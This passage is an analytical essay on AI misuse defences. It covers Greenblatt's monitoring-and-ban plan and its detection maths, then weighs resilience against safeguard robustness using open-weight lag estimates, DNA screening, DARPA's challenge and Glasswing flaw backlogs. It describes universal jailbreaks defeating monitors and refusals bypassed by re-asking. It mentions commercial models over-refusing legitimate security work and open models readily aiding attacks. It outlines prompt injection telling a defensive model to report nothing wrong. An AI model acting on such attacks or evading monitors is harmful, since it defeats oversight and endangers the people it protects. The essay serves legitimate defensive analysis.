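Redwood Research's blog post *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* sets out a plan. The provider removes sensitive biology from the main model's training data and offers a second model trained with it. Users of the second model must show identification, such as a passport, and pay perhaps five times the normal price. Several monitoring models score every exchange, and human experts read the most suspicious 0.1% to 1%. The provider permanently bans anyone it finds seeking a biological weapon and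 reports them to the FBI. It also bans anyone it finds attempting a jailbreak, so attackers cannot keep testing ideas against the live system.

The monitors differ on purpose. One might receive only the question, another only the answer, and a third a paraphrase. An attacker would have to fool the main model and all the monitors repeatedly, without learning which attempts had nearly failed.

### How often the provider catches the user

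Greenblatt supposed that misuse takes 100 queries and that the provider catches each one with a probability of only 5%. If the chances are independent, the probability of missing all 100 is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

The provider therefore catches the user 99.4% of the time, so a monitor that misses 19 out of 20 dangerous queries is enough here. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the following calculations show.

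| Assumptions | Chance of catching one user |
|---|---|
| 100 queries, independent 5% chance for each | 99.4% |
| 30 queries, same chance | 79% |
| 10 queries, same chance | 40% |
| 100 queries, half of users never detectable, 10% chance per query for the rest | 50% |
| 100 queries, monitor catches all of a user's queries or none | 5% |

The second and third rows matter if models become so capable that an attacker needs only a few answers. Greenblatt acknowledged this possibility but thought such brief help would probably not matter much. A commenter on *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* was more worried, because a model better than any human expert might make real progress on a weapon in response to a single question. If a user needs only ten queries, the provider would have to detect each one with a probability of about 40% to have a 99.4% chance of catching that user.

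In the last two rows, the average chance of catching a query is still 5%, but the misses are correlated. A universal jailbreak that also fooled the monitors would have this effect, because asking 100 questions would then be hardly riskier than asking one. Greenblatt's varied monitors and bans should make such a jailbreak harder to find, but the 99.4% figure doesn't account for someone finding one.

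Even without correlation, the provider has to stop every attacker. If 200 people try, and each has a 0.6% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is

$$1 - 0.994^{200} \approx 70\%$$

Greenblatt anticipated this objection and proposed that the provider close the biology service, or make its monitoring much more reliable, if more than three FBI investigations were open at once. If attackers came one after another, the chance that one would succeed before the provider had caught four would be about 2%. The rule would help much less if many people tried at the same time, or if reviewers and investigators took weeks to act.

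In hacking, one successful query matters little, because many capable hackers already exist and a model does damage mainly by making their work cheaper. Greenblatt suggested that a provider aiming to keep losses below $100 million might only need to keep criminal queries below about 100,000, at $1,000 of damage per query. The provider could miss many criminal queries and still meet that goal, but it would have to monitor its main service, where identity checks might not be practical.

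### What human review would cost

O'Gara replied that the plan still relies on automated monitors, and that weak ones leave more work for people. In the extreme case, people would read everything. O'Gara estimated what this would cost for a ChatGPT subscriber who pays $20 a month, assuming 300 queries a month and 15 seconds to review each. The review would take 1.25 hours a month and cost $6.25 at $5 an hour, $12.50 at $10 and $18.75 at $15. At a cent per search, reading all of Google's roughly 3 trillion annual searches would cost about $30 billion, or two-thirds of O'Gara's estimate of the profit from search.

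An automated filter that could safely discard 99% of queries would cut the $6.25 to about 6 cents. O'Gara doubted that filters were reliable enough, because attacks on detection systems often succeeded at least half the time. Greenblatt answered that if misuse takes many queries, a filter can miss most of the dangerous ones and still catch the user. O'Gara then accepted that Claude 2 could probably meet the 5% standard, but warned that new attacks, especially through images, might make monitoring harder. Both agreed that more robust monitors would reduce the cost.

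Fifteen seconds is also too short for the expert review Greenblatt had in mind. Suppose a biologist who costs $100 an hour spends ten minutes on each flagged exchange. Reviewing 0.1% of a user's 300 monthly queries would then cost $5 a month, nearly as much as O'Gara's cheapest estimate for reading everything quickly. The biology service could cover this by charging more, but a general chat service would find that harder.

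The monitors would flag honest users too. If they flag 0.1% of harmless queries at random, someone who sends 300 a month has about a 26% chance of being flagged at least once that month. The human reviewer is there to keep most of these flags from leading to a ban.

### What later practice has tested

O'Gara noted during the exchange that nobody had publicly built or tested such a system. AI companies have since built much of it. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes automated detection combined with human reviewers, who can suspend accounts and, in egregious cases, notify the police. The vetted-access programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic do some of the identity checking.

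The assumption that a caught user faces an investigation has less support. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal investigation of events in the summer of 2025. Hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, mostly poisons, and experts judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the newspaper that it refers cases it considers credible, real-world dangers.

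The law generally leaves this choice to the company. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, the United States does not require AI companies to report most such requests. Without referrals, Greenblatt's limit of three open investigations never takes effect, however many people the monitors catch. A user who is banned but not reported can also try another provider, or open a new account where nobody checks identities.

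The reported number doesn't establish that there were 200 simultaneous attackers, though it makes that many easier to imagine. Asking about a poison is very different from making a weapon, and some of the users may have been curious or doing legitimate research.

The value of detection depends on what the company does next, as a case unrelated to biology shows. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's scanning systems had found the account of the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which eight people died. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for not alerting them, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. Nobody knows whether telling the police would have prevented the attack.

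OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown and no earlier figure for comparison, so outsiders cannot tell whether referrals have increased, how many involved biology, or whether any led to an investigation.

Commercial pressure may also weaken the plan. One reader of Greenblatt's post predicted that a biology student would leave a provider after a mistaken ban and pay more for one with looser rules. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI executives told staff that models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. The executives were talking about refusals, not bans, but a company that worries about losing researchers has a reason to be lenient with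 both.

The 5% detection rate and the independence of misses remain the least tested assumptions. Greenblatt proposed testing them by hiring several teams of biologists and jailbreak experts to attempt about 50 varied queries each. If the provider detects 5% of queries and misses are independent, it should catch a team about 92% of the time. The attacks on Anthropic's classifiers were a different test, because attackers could keep trying after being blocked. But experts found universal jailbreaks for one version of the classifiers, so misses could plausibly be correlated.

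*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a newer proposal, tries to include this danger in the calculation. It describes how a developer could argue from evidence that the risk of misuse stays below a set threshold. It simulates what happens when somebody releases a jailbreak while other users are partway through an attempt at misuse. The simulation assumes that the release does not change how often people make such attempts, but a working jailbreak could well attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

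Greenblatt's plan does not cover open-weight models, which run outside the provider's control. A reader who tests models for biological risks called this "the hard part" of preventing misuse. Greenblatt replied that developers should not release the weights of models that make biological weapons much easier to build, at least until defences against such weapons are strong enough. No single provider can ensure that all developers withhold those weights or that the defences become strong enough.

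## The argument for spending on societal resilience instead

A developer's safeguards cannot stop an attacker who uses somebody else's model, and open-weight models now reach the level of earlier closed models within months. Some researchers therefore want society to prepare for attackers who have those abilities, for example by protecting hospitals' computers and detecting outbreaks sooner. The case for spending the next dollar on such preparation, and not on making models more robust, has four premises:

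- Safeguards sometimes fail.
- Safeguards protect only the models that carry them.
- Equally capable open-weight models follow within months.
- Resilience reduces harm whichever model an attacker uses.

There is strong evidence that safeguards fail and that many models lack them. Open-weight models match the best closed models within months, but by then the best closed models have usually improved further. Even if all four premises hold, the best way to spend the next dollar also depends on how many attackers need the protected model and what each measure costs.

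### Gaps that more robust models would leave

The AI Security Institute has found a way past every system it has tested. Making those systems more robust would reduce such failures but would not affect attackers who have other models. Some developers release models with no safeguards, as Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). The French company Mistral did this with some of its models to let users test and refine their own moderation. Small teams can cheaply remove safeguards once they have a model's parameters, and parameters that a company means to keep private can leak. Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request.

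Bernardi and colleagues expect the number of developers to grow because training keeps getting cheaper. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. A government that wanted safeguards on every model above a fixed level of ability would have to supervise more developers each year, and eventually perhaps private individuals.

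A safeguard can also work as its developer intended and still let misuse through. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued this in 2024 in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is a phishing email, which might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask them to open a link. Only the page behind the link is malicious, and the model writes the email without access to that page. A model could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write ordinary business emails too. Similarly, most questions someone making a biological weapon would ask are about general biology.

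This argument is strongest where honest and criminal requests look alike. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever the user's purpose, and that models should refuse to produce it. A provider can also learn more about a user's purpose from hundreds of requests on the same account, or from an identity check, than from a single request.

### How far behind open-weight models are

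Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and finding the earliest closed model that did as well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. The gap in general ability was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

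Hacking ability matters more for misuse, and the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in it. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. The Institute gives the second result less weight because it has few such simulations. It measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

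Three later estimates fall in a similar range. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI published its own estimate for hacking, by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The newest figure comes from the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

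| Source | Date | What the tests measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

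The estimates show no clear trend, partly because they use different tests. The lag also changes from week to week. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, simply because time had passed. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving fast. By Raschka's measure of general ability, an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, was only 95 days behind at its release. But in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Institute and its American counterpart found that it performed "significantly below" the newest closed models on hacking. The Institute had also warned that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict how soon open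 models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose hacking ability had jumped in April.

Few attackers can run the best open-weight models on their own equipment. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's large AI chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top score. But attackers can rent chips, and prices are low. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost the Institute's testers about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the two closed Claude models. And Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year.

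Attackers may not need the most capable models. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a newer version of GLM-5.2, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. The safeguards on open models also do little to stop such work. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused the Institute's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without resisting.

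### Acting after a model has helped an attacker

If attackers will soon have these abilities anyway, society can try to make them less harmful. Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of five stages, in which a developer builds an ability into a model, the model spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Safeguards act on the first two stages. Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for measures that act on the last three and take the models and their spread as given.

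In the paper's main example, a criminal uses a language model to write deceptive emails tailored to each recipient, steals secrets from an arms manufacturer and sells them to a foreign state. Avoidance makes the attempt less likely. The manufacturer can make its employees' contact details harder to find, and governments can make punishment more certain. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by training employees to spot such emails or requiring a colleague's approval to open the most sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage once the criminal has gained access. The manufacturer might keep false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer cannot trust what it has bought.

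The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that avoidance prevents 20% of attempts, defence stops 30% of the rest, and remedy reduces the damage from successful attempts by 20%. Expected harm would then fall by about 55%, although no single measure would reduce it by more than 30% on its own. All three measures work regardless of which model or person wrote the emails.

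However, each resilience measure usually covers only one kind of harm, though it applies whichever model an attacker uses. Training employees to recognize phishing, for example, does nothing against a biological virus. The developer of a widely used model can use the same methods to guard it against misuse for phishing, hacking and biology, but those safeguards cover only that model.

### The lag as time to prepare

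Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the months before an ability spreads. Her essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, responds to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, protecting model parameters from theft and adding safeguards. Toner agrees that AI could soon help terrorists cause mass casualties and that society is not ready, but she doesn't think the answer is to prevent access indefinitely.

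Toner's reason is that the cost of training a model to any given level of ability falls quickly. The most capable model of the day always needs an enormous amount of computing power, so governments can keep track of the few companies able to train it. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough to help make smallpox or attack a power grid, and once one model reaches that level, training others to match it keeps getting cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would end up watching anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

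Toner would use the buffer to prepare defences. Governments could teach power and water companies about coming attacks, and software makers could build the best models into defensive tools before attackers had anything as good. She also suggests measures against disease, such as vaccines that work against many viruses and stockpiles of protective equipment. She offers these ideas as sketches because she is not an expert in either field.

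Developers can also lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of models with dangerous abilities, which Toner supports for limited periods, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting those abilities earlier. If researchers saw an ability coming six months before the first closed model had it, and open models followed six months after the closed one, defenders would have a year to prepare.

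### One chokepoint or many defences

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access to models is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. A cheaper way of training models could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if society had prepared no other defenses. Resilience distributes the work among many organizations, so one can fail while the others keep working.

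Their historical example is computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down large shopping sites. Software companies responded with faster fixes, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers. For years, anyone has also been able to download programs that find software flaws at a scale no person could match. These programs became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have fuller access to the systems they test.

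The comparison may be too optimistic. After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to turn it into a working exploit, which has usually taken an expert. The Firefox experiment suggests that an open-weight model can now do much of that work too. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might again give attackers an advantage for a time, and that schools, hospitals and small government agencies would be at real risk.

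They object most to government measures that respond to predicted harm, burden companies instead of attackers, and bypass ordinary lawmaking. The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 arguably did all three.

### "Instead" and "as well"

None of these authors proposes taking money from developers' safeguards to pay for resilience. Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to safeguards, and compare using both to building flood defences while cutting emissions. They cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

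Toner offers an alternative to blocking access indefinitely, but she is open to safeguards as part of a broader strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor came closest to arguing for resilience instead of robustness in 2024, when they wrote that defences against misuse must "primarily" be outside models, though they added that testing and aligning models is not useless. In their 2026 essay, they oppose government limits on what companies may release, but a company can improve its own classifiers without such limits.

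Moving the next dollar from robustness to resilience therefore needs a further argument about how much harm each would prevent.

### An illustrative comparison of returns

A simple calculation shows what that argument would need to establish. Suppose a share *s* of attackers can get the help they need only from a protected model, whose safeguards fail with probability *b*. All other attackers have an equally useful model without safeguards. If every attacker who gets help does the same damage, expected harm is proportional to

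$$s\,b + (1-s)$$

With *s* = 0.5 and *b* = 10%, expected harm is 0.55. If the developer halves *b* to 5%, expected harm falls by about 4.5%, to 0.525. With *s* = 0.95, the same improvement lowers it by about 33%, from 0.145 to 0.0975. A resilience measure that cuts the damage from every attack by 10% cuts expected harm by 10% in both cases.

The table extends the example. All the figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

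| Share of attackers who need the protected model (*s*) | Harm prevented by cutting *b* from 10% to 5% | By then cutting *b* from 5% to 2.5% | By cutting *b* from 10% to zero | By the resilience measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 9% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 8% | 29% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 33% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 10% |

When half the attackers have another model, even a perfect safeguard prevents less harm than the resilience measure. Halving *b* from 10% to 5% prevents more harm than the resilience measure only if *s* is above about 0.71.

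The table also shows one way that returns to robustness can diminish. Unless every attacker needs the protected model, each further halving removes a smaller percentage of the remaining harm, because a growing share of it comes from attackers the safeguard never affects. This happens even if each halving costs the developer no more than the last.

Cost can reverse the ranking. Suppose expected harm is $1 billion a year and *s* is 0.5. Halving *b* would prevent about $45 million of harm, and the resilience measure would prevent $100 million. If the safeguard costs $5 million and the resilience measure $50 million, the safeguard prevents $9 of harm per dollar and the resilience measure $2. The safeguard should come first, although both are worth buying. At *s* = 0.5, the safeguard is the better buy whenever it costs less than about 45% as much as the resilience measure. At *s* = 0.95, it can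 cost up to 3.3 times as much and still be the better buy.

An assessment of a safeguard should include its effect on honest users, some of whom are defenders. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, commercial models refused much of the work. If halving *b* meant stricter refusals that hindered defenders enough to raise the damage from every attack by 5%, the entire benefit of halving *b* at *s* = 0.5 would disappear.

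### Which attackers need the protected model

The value of *s* depends on what the attacker is trying to do. Anthropic found that several other models, including an open-weight one, could identify the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find. For that task, *s* was probably low, at least among attackers able to run or rent an open model. For attacks that only the newest closed models can carry out, *s* must be much higher.

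It also depends on the field. The Institute measured only hacking and warned against applying its results to other abilities, so its lag of four to seven months is weak evidence about biological weapons. A skilled group that can adapt an open model might also do far more damage than a hundred novices who depend on a public chatbot. To calculate expected harm, *s* should be the share of potential damage that depends on the protected model, because counting attackers could mislead.

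For any fixed ability, *s* falls over time. Suppose it is 0.95 for six months, until an open-weight model catches up, and 0.1 for the next two and a half years. Over the three years, halving *b* from 10% to 5% would reduce total harm by only about 1.5%. The 10% resilience measure would reduce it by about 8%, even if it took a year to put in place. But this calculation covers only a single ability. Each new ability starts its own period of high *s*, so a developer whose safeguards carry over from one model to the next benefits from them repeatedly.

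The formula makes two other simplifications that favour resilience. It treats the alternatives to the best model as equally good, but an attacker who fails to jailbreak that model may have to settle for a weaker one and do less damage. It also assumes that one resilience measure reduces every kind of damage equally.

### Robustness buys the time that resilience needs

Toner's buffer exists only while attackers cannot fully use the newest closed models. Companies offer many of these models to the public, so their safeguards are often what holds attackers back. If a novice could get past the safeguards on launch day, attackers would gain the new ability immediately, even if open-weight models were far behind. Bernardi and colleagues likewise recommend releasing models in stages to give society time to adapt.

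In the three-year example, removing the existing safeguards would raise total harm by about 28%, while halving their failure rate would lower it by only 1.5%. A developer could therefore be quite wrong to cut its current spending on safeguards, even if it is right to spend its next dollar elsewhere.

People who favour resilience can reply that buying time requires good safeguards for some months, not nearly perfect ones. The time is also wasted if nobody uses it. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the US federal government has done little so far, and blame the number of bodies that would have to cooperate. Congress would need to pass laws and provide money, agencies to work together, and thousands of local organizations to act on the advice. Issuing an order to a single AI company is much easier.

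Past adaptation has also taken longer than a few months. According to AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, complaints about car safety peaked in 1965 and road deaths began to fall around 1970. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking took decades. If a programme needs years, extending the lag from six months to seven will help very little, and much less than starting before the dangerous model exists.

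### Harms that society cannot absorb

Nobody can reverse the deaths from an engineered pandemic, whereas a bank can refund stolen money and a company can restore its files from backups. Toner accepts that a single attack might kill thousands or millions of people. Reducing the damage from such an attack by 10% would still leave a catastrophe, but a safeguard may prevent it altogether. A government could reasonably prefer a policy that makes the worst outcome much less likely over another with the same expected harm.

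This is a good reason not to rely on remedy alone, but it is a weaker objection to resilience as a whole, because avoidance also acts before any harm occurs. A company that refuses to make a dangerous DNA sequence can stop an attack as completely as a model that refuses to explain how to make it, and the company can also stop attackers who used an open-weight model. Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize these physical steps because somebody with perfect instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

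If open-weight models become able to help with such a weapon, making closed models more robust will not prevent a catastrophe that begins with an open one. Greenblatt proposed withholding such weights at least until defences are strong enough. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms may become permanent before institutions can respond. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, and she doubts that adaptation would protect people from AI systems that escape human control.

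### When the attacker targets the user's own model

The argument for resilience assumes that attackers want help from a model and will take it from any model that offers it. In prompt injection, the attacker wants to control someone else's assistant. An open-weight model on the attacker's own computer cannot reach the victim's inbox. The attacker has to get past the protections on the victim's assistant, so *s* is 1, and halving the failure rate halves the expected harm.

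Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish prompt injection from misuse and say their argument applies less strongly to it. Some of the best protection against prompt injection is still outside the model. The CaMeL system, for example, limits what an assistant may do with information from an untrusted message. But the developer or the business that deploys the assistant has to build those limits, and they protect only that assistant. Public spending on vaccines or backup power cannot replace those limits.

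Resilience may come to depend on robust models. Toner and Bernardi et al. both want defenders to use AI to find flaws and detect attacks. A model that examines a suspicious email or an attack log reads text that the attacker may have written, and the attacker could hide instructions in that text telling the model to report that nothing is wrong. If thousands of hospitals relied on the same defensive model, an attack that worked at one could work at all of them.

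### Whose money it is

AI companies pay for their safeguards out of their own revenue, while governments, hospitals, DNA suppliers and other businesses pay for most resilience, so there is no single budget from which somebody can allocate "the next dollar". If an AI company spent less on classifiers, it could keep the savings or lower its prices, and nothing would direct the money to a hospital's IT department.

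In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say that one advantage of resilience is that it does not impose costs on AI companies. Two years earlier, they wrote that defences outside models impose "a great cost on the rest of society". They argued that developers should bear some of that cost because they profit from the beneficial uses of AI, but that no legal tool could make them do so.

Lawmakers could make AI companies help pay for societal resilience, through a levy or through liability for some kinds of misuse. They have made manufacturers pay for public safety before, by requiring seat belts in cars. Companies can also contribute voluntarily, as OpenAI does with grants for cybersecurity. Without such contributions, the argument for spending on resilience instead of robustness applies mainly to those who can fund either, such as governments and charitable foundations, and to researchers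 choosing what to work on. Money they spend on making a company's model more robust may also replace money that the company would have spent anyway, while a small hospital may have nobody else to pay for its defences.

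## What is known about whether resilience measures work

Researchers have tested parts of a few resilience measures, but they have not measured how much harm these measures prevent when attackers use AI. The most detailed evidence comes from biology and computer security. In one test, repaired software for screening synthetic DNA orders caught 97% of the dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. AI systems can find many software flaws cheaply, but people fix those flaws much more slowly. Health-care organizations take more than a year on average to patch one.

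### What the Safety Report could draw on

Bengio and colleagues write that many resilience measures for AI are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation. Their examples, from DNA screening to offline backups, come from experience with harms that did not involve AI. That experience is still useful, because a backup that restores a hospital's files after an ordinary ransomware attack should also restore them after one planned with a language model. But it cannot show how well a measure would work against far more attacks, or against attackers who use AI to find ways around it.

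The report also includes a World Economic Forum survey that asked 409 people in 57 countries how prepared they thought their countries were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The answers measure respondents' confidence, which may not match how prepared their countries are.

According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers know too little about which AI risks are most likely and whether resilience measures work. Not knowing which risks are likely makes the measures harder to test, because a trial has to count how often a harm occurs. If engineered epidemics are very rare with or without DNA screening, no country can learn from its own records how many of them screening prevented.

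### How DNA screening works

Laboratories order custom DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which builds the molecule and ships it. To screen an order before filling it, the company uses software that compares the sequence with a large database, according to *Beyond sequence similarity*. Some entries in the database are "sequences of concern", mostly from dangerous organisms. If the closest match is one of these, the software flags the order. Otherwise the company can clear it. As a separate safeguard, companies may also check who the customer is.

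This method can miss a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing on the list. It can also flag harmless genes that come from a regulated organism. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes a test of BLAST, the leading program for comparing sequences. On average, 34% of its results wrongly indicated a similarity to a sequence of concern from a pathogen or toxin. Like a language model's false refusals, these false alarms can delay honest researchers and take up reviewers' time.

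### Proteins that AI has redesigned

A gene contains the instructions for making a protein. AI design tools can suggest changes to a protein's building blocks that should leave its function intact, so that the gene for the new version looks unlike the one in the database. The new gene is an adversarial example for the screening software. The attacker must keep the protein working, much as someone who rewords a harmful request must keep its meaning.

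In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues tested this attack on several screening systems. According to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, AI-made variants of certain proteins got past at least one system in every case. The team then repaired the software, and the new version flagged 97% of the variants.

Software with a 3% miss rate protects well against someone who places a single order. If each variant had an independent 3% chance of getting through, an attacker who ordered 23 different ones would have an even chance of receiving at least one. The software would also flag about 22 of the orders, which should be enough to expose the attacker if the companies share what they see. An attacker who could run the same software privately could test variants without that risk.

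These figures may overstate the danger, because a variant that escapes screening is harmless if it does not function. Researchers have so far confirmed the function of only some redesigned proteins in the laboratory, as *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* points out, and nobody knows how many of the others work. The same article warns that somebody could in theory build a harmful construct without using any sequence from a pathogen, a problem that the repair does not address.

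So far, whole genomes designed by AI have closely resembled natural ones. *ADAPT* reports that researchers published the first working genomes generated entirely by AI in September 2025. These were based on a virus that infects bacteria, and were similar enough to its natural genome for existing screening to detect. Specialists are still studying how long screening by comparison with natural genomes will remain useful. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Microsoft, two DNA makers and several screening organizations, examines this problem.

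### Suppliers that do not screen

Better screening software only helps if companies use it. Screening began in 2009 as a voluntary standard of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group. The UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have since put forward guidance or legislation, but when a standard is voluntary, an attacker can look for a supplier that does not follow it. Laboratories can also make DNA themselves on benchtop machines, which is one reason the consortium updated its rules.

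Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of suppliers do not screen orders, the rest use software that catches 97% of dangerous orders, and attackers choose a supplier at random. Screening then stops 87.3% of dangerous orders. Perfecting the software would raise this to 90%, while persuading the remaining suppliers to use the existing software would raise it to 97%. If attackers seek out the suppliers that do not screen, even perfect software stops none of their orders, just as making one model more robust does not stop attackers who can switch to another.

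### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best controlled test of AI for cyber defence is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA held from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real software in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws and produced 11 repairs for such flaws, all in Java programs. They found six real flaws in programs written in C, an older language common in basic software, but repaired none.

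The systems submitted a repair in 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. A task could be a repair, a demonstration that a flaw existed, a verdict on someone else's warning, or a report linking these. Several teams often completed the same task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending on computing and language models at $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team repaired. A single team would have spent less but would probably have repaired fewer flaws.

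Even $8,300 is not much for a serious flaw, since companies pay outsiders up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting one. But the figure excludes the cost of two years of development and $8.5 million in prizes for the top three teams.

The competition was also easier than ordinary maintenance in some ways. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that the organizers modelled most of the planted flaws on past ones and scored only projects that came with test programs that feed them unusual inputs, which many real projects lack. Reliability mattered more than clever techniques. The winning system kept running throughout, while others stalled, possibly because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space.

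For most teams, more than 75% of the repairs their systems submitted were correct, but for two teams the figures were 31.7% and 23.3%, mainly because of bursts of bad submissions on a few projects. The organizers could check every repair against flaws they knew about, but a volunteer who received the same repairs would have to find the bad ones alone.

### The backlog from Project Glasswing

Real maintainers have received such reports in large numbers through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to let selected organizations search their own software with Mythos Preview before equally capable models became widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks.

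Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The May figures below come from that announcement and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the running totals on the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
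| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. The number of reported but unfixed flaws tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At the same pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

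The true backlog is probably smaller. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss the fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some describe flaws that do not exist. By November, outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws and judged 94.2% of those to be real.

A shortage of people's time slows both the checking and the fixing of flaws. Anthropic cannot check its findings fast enough, and some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average. Paid staff working on their own code have moved faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and business customers used a weaker Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

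### Disputes over the Glasswing figures

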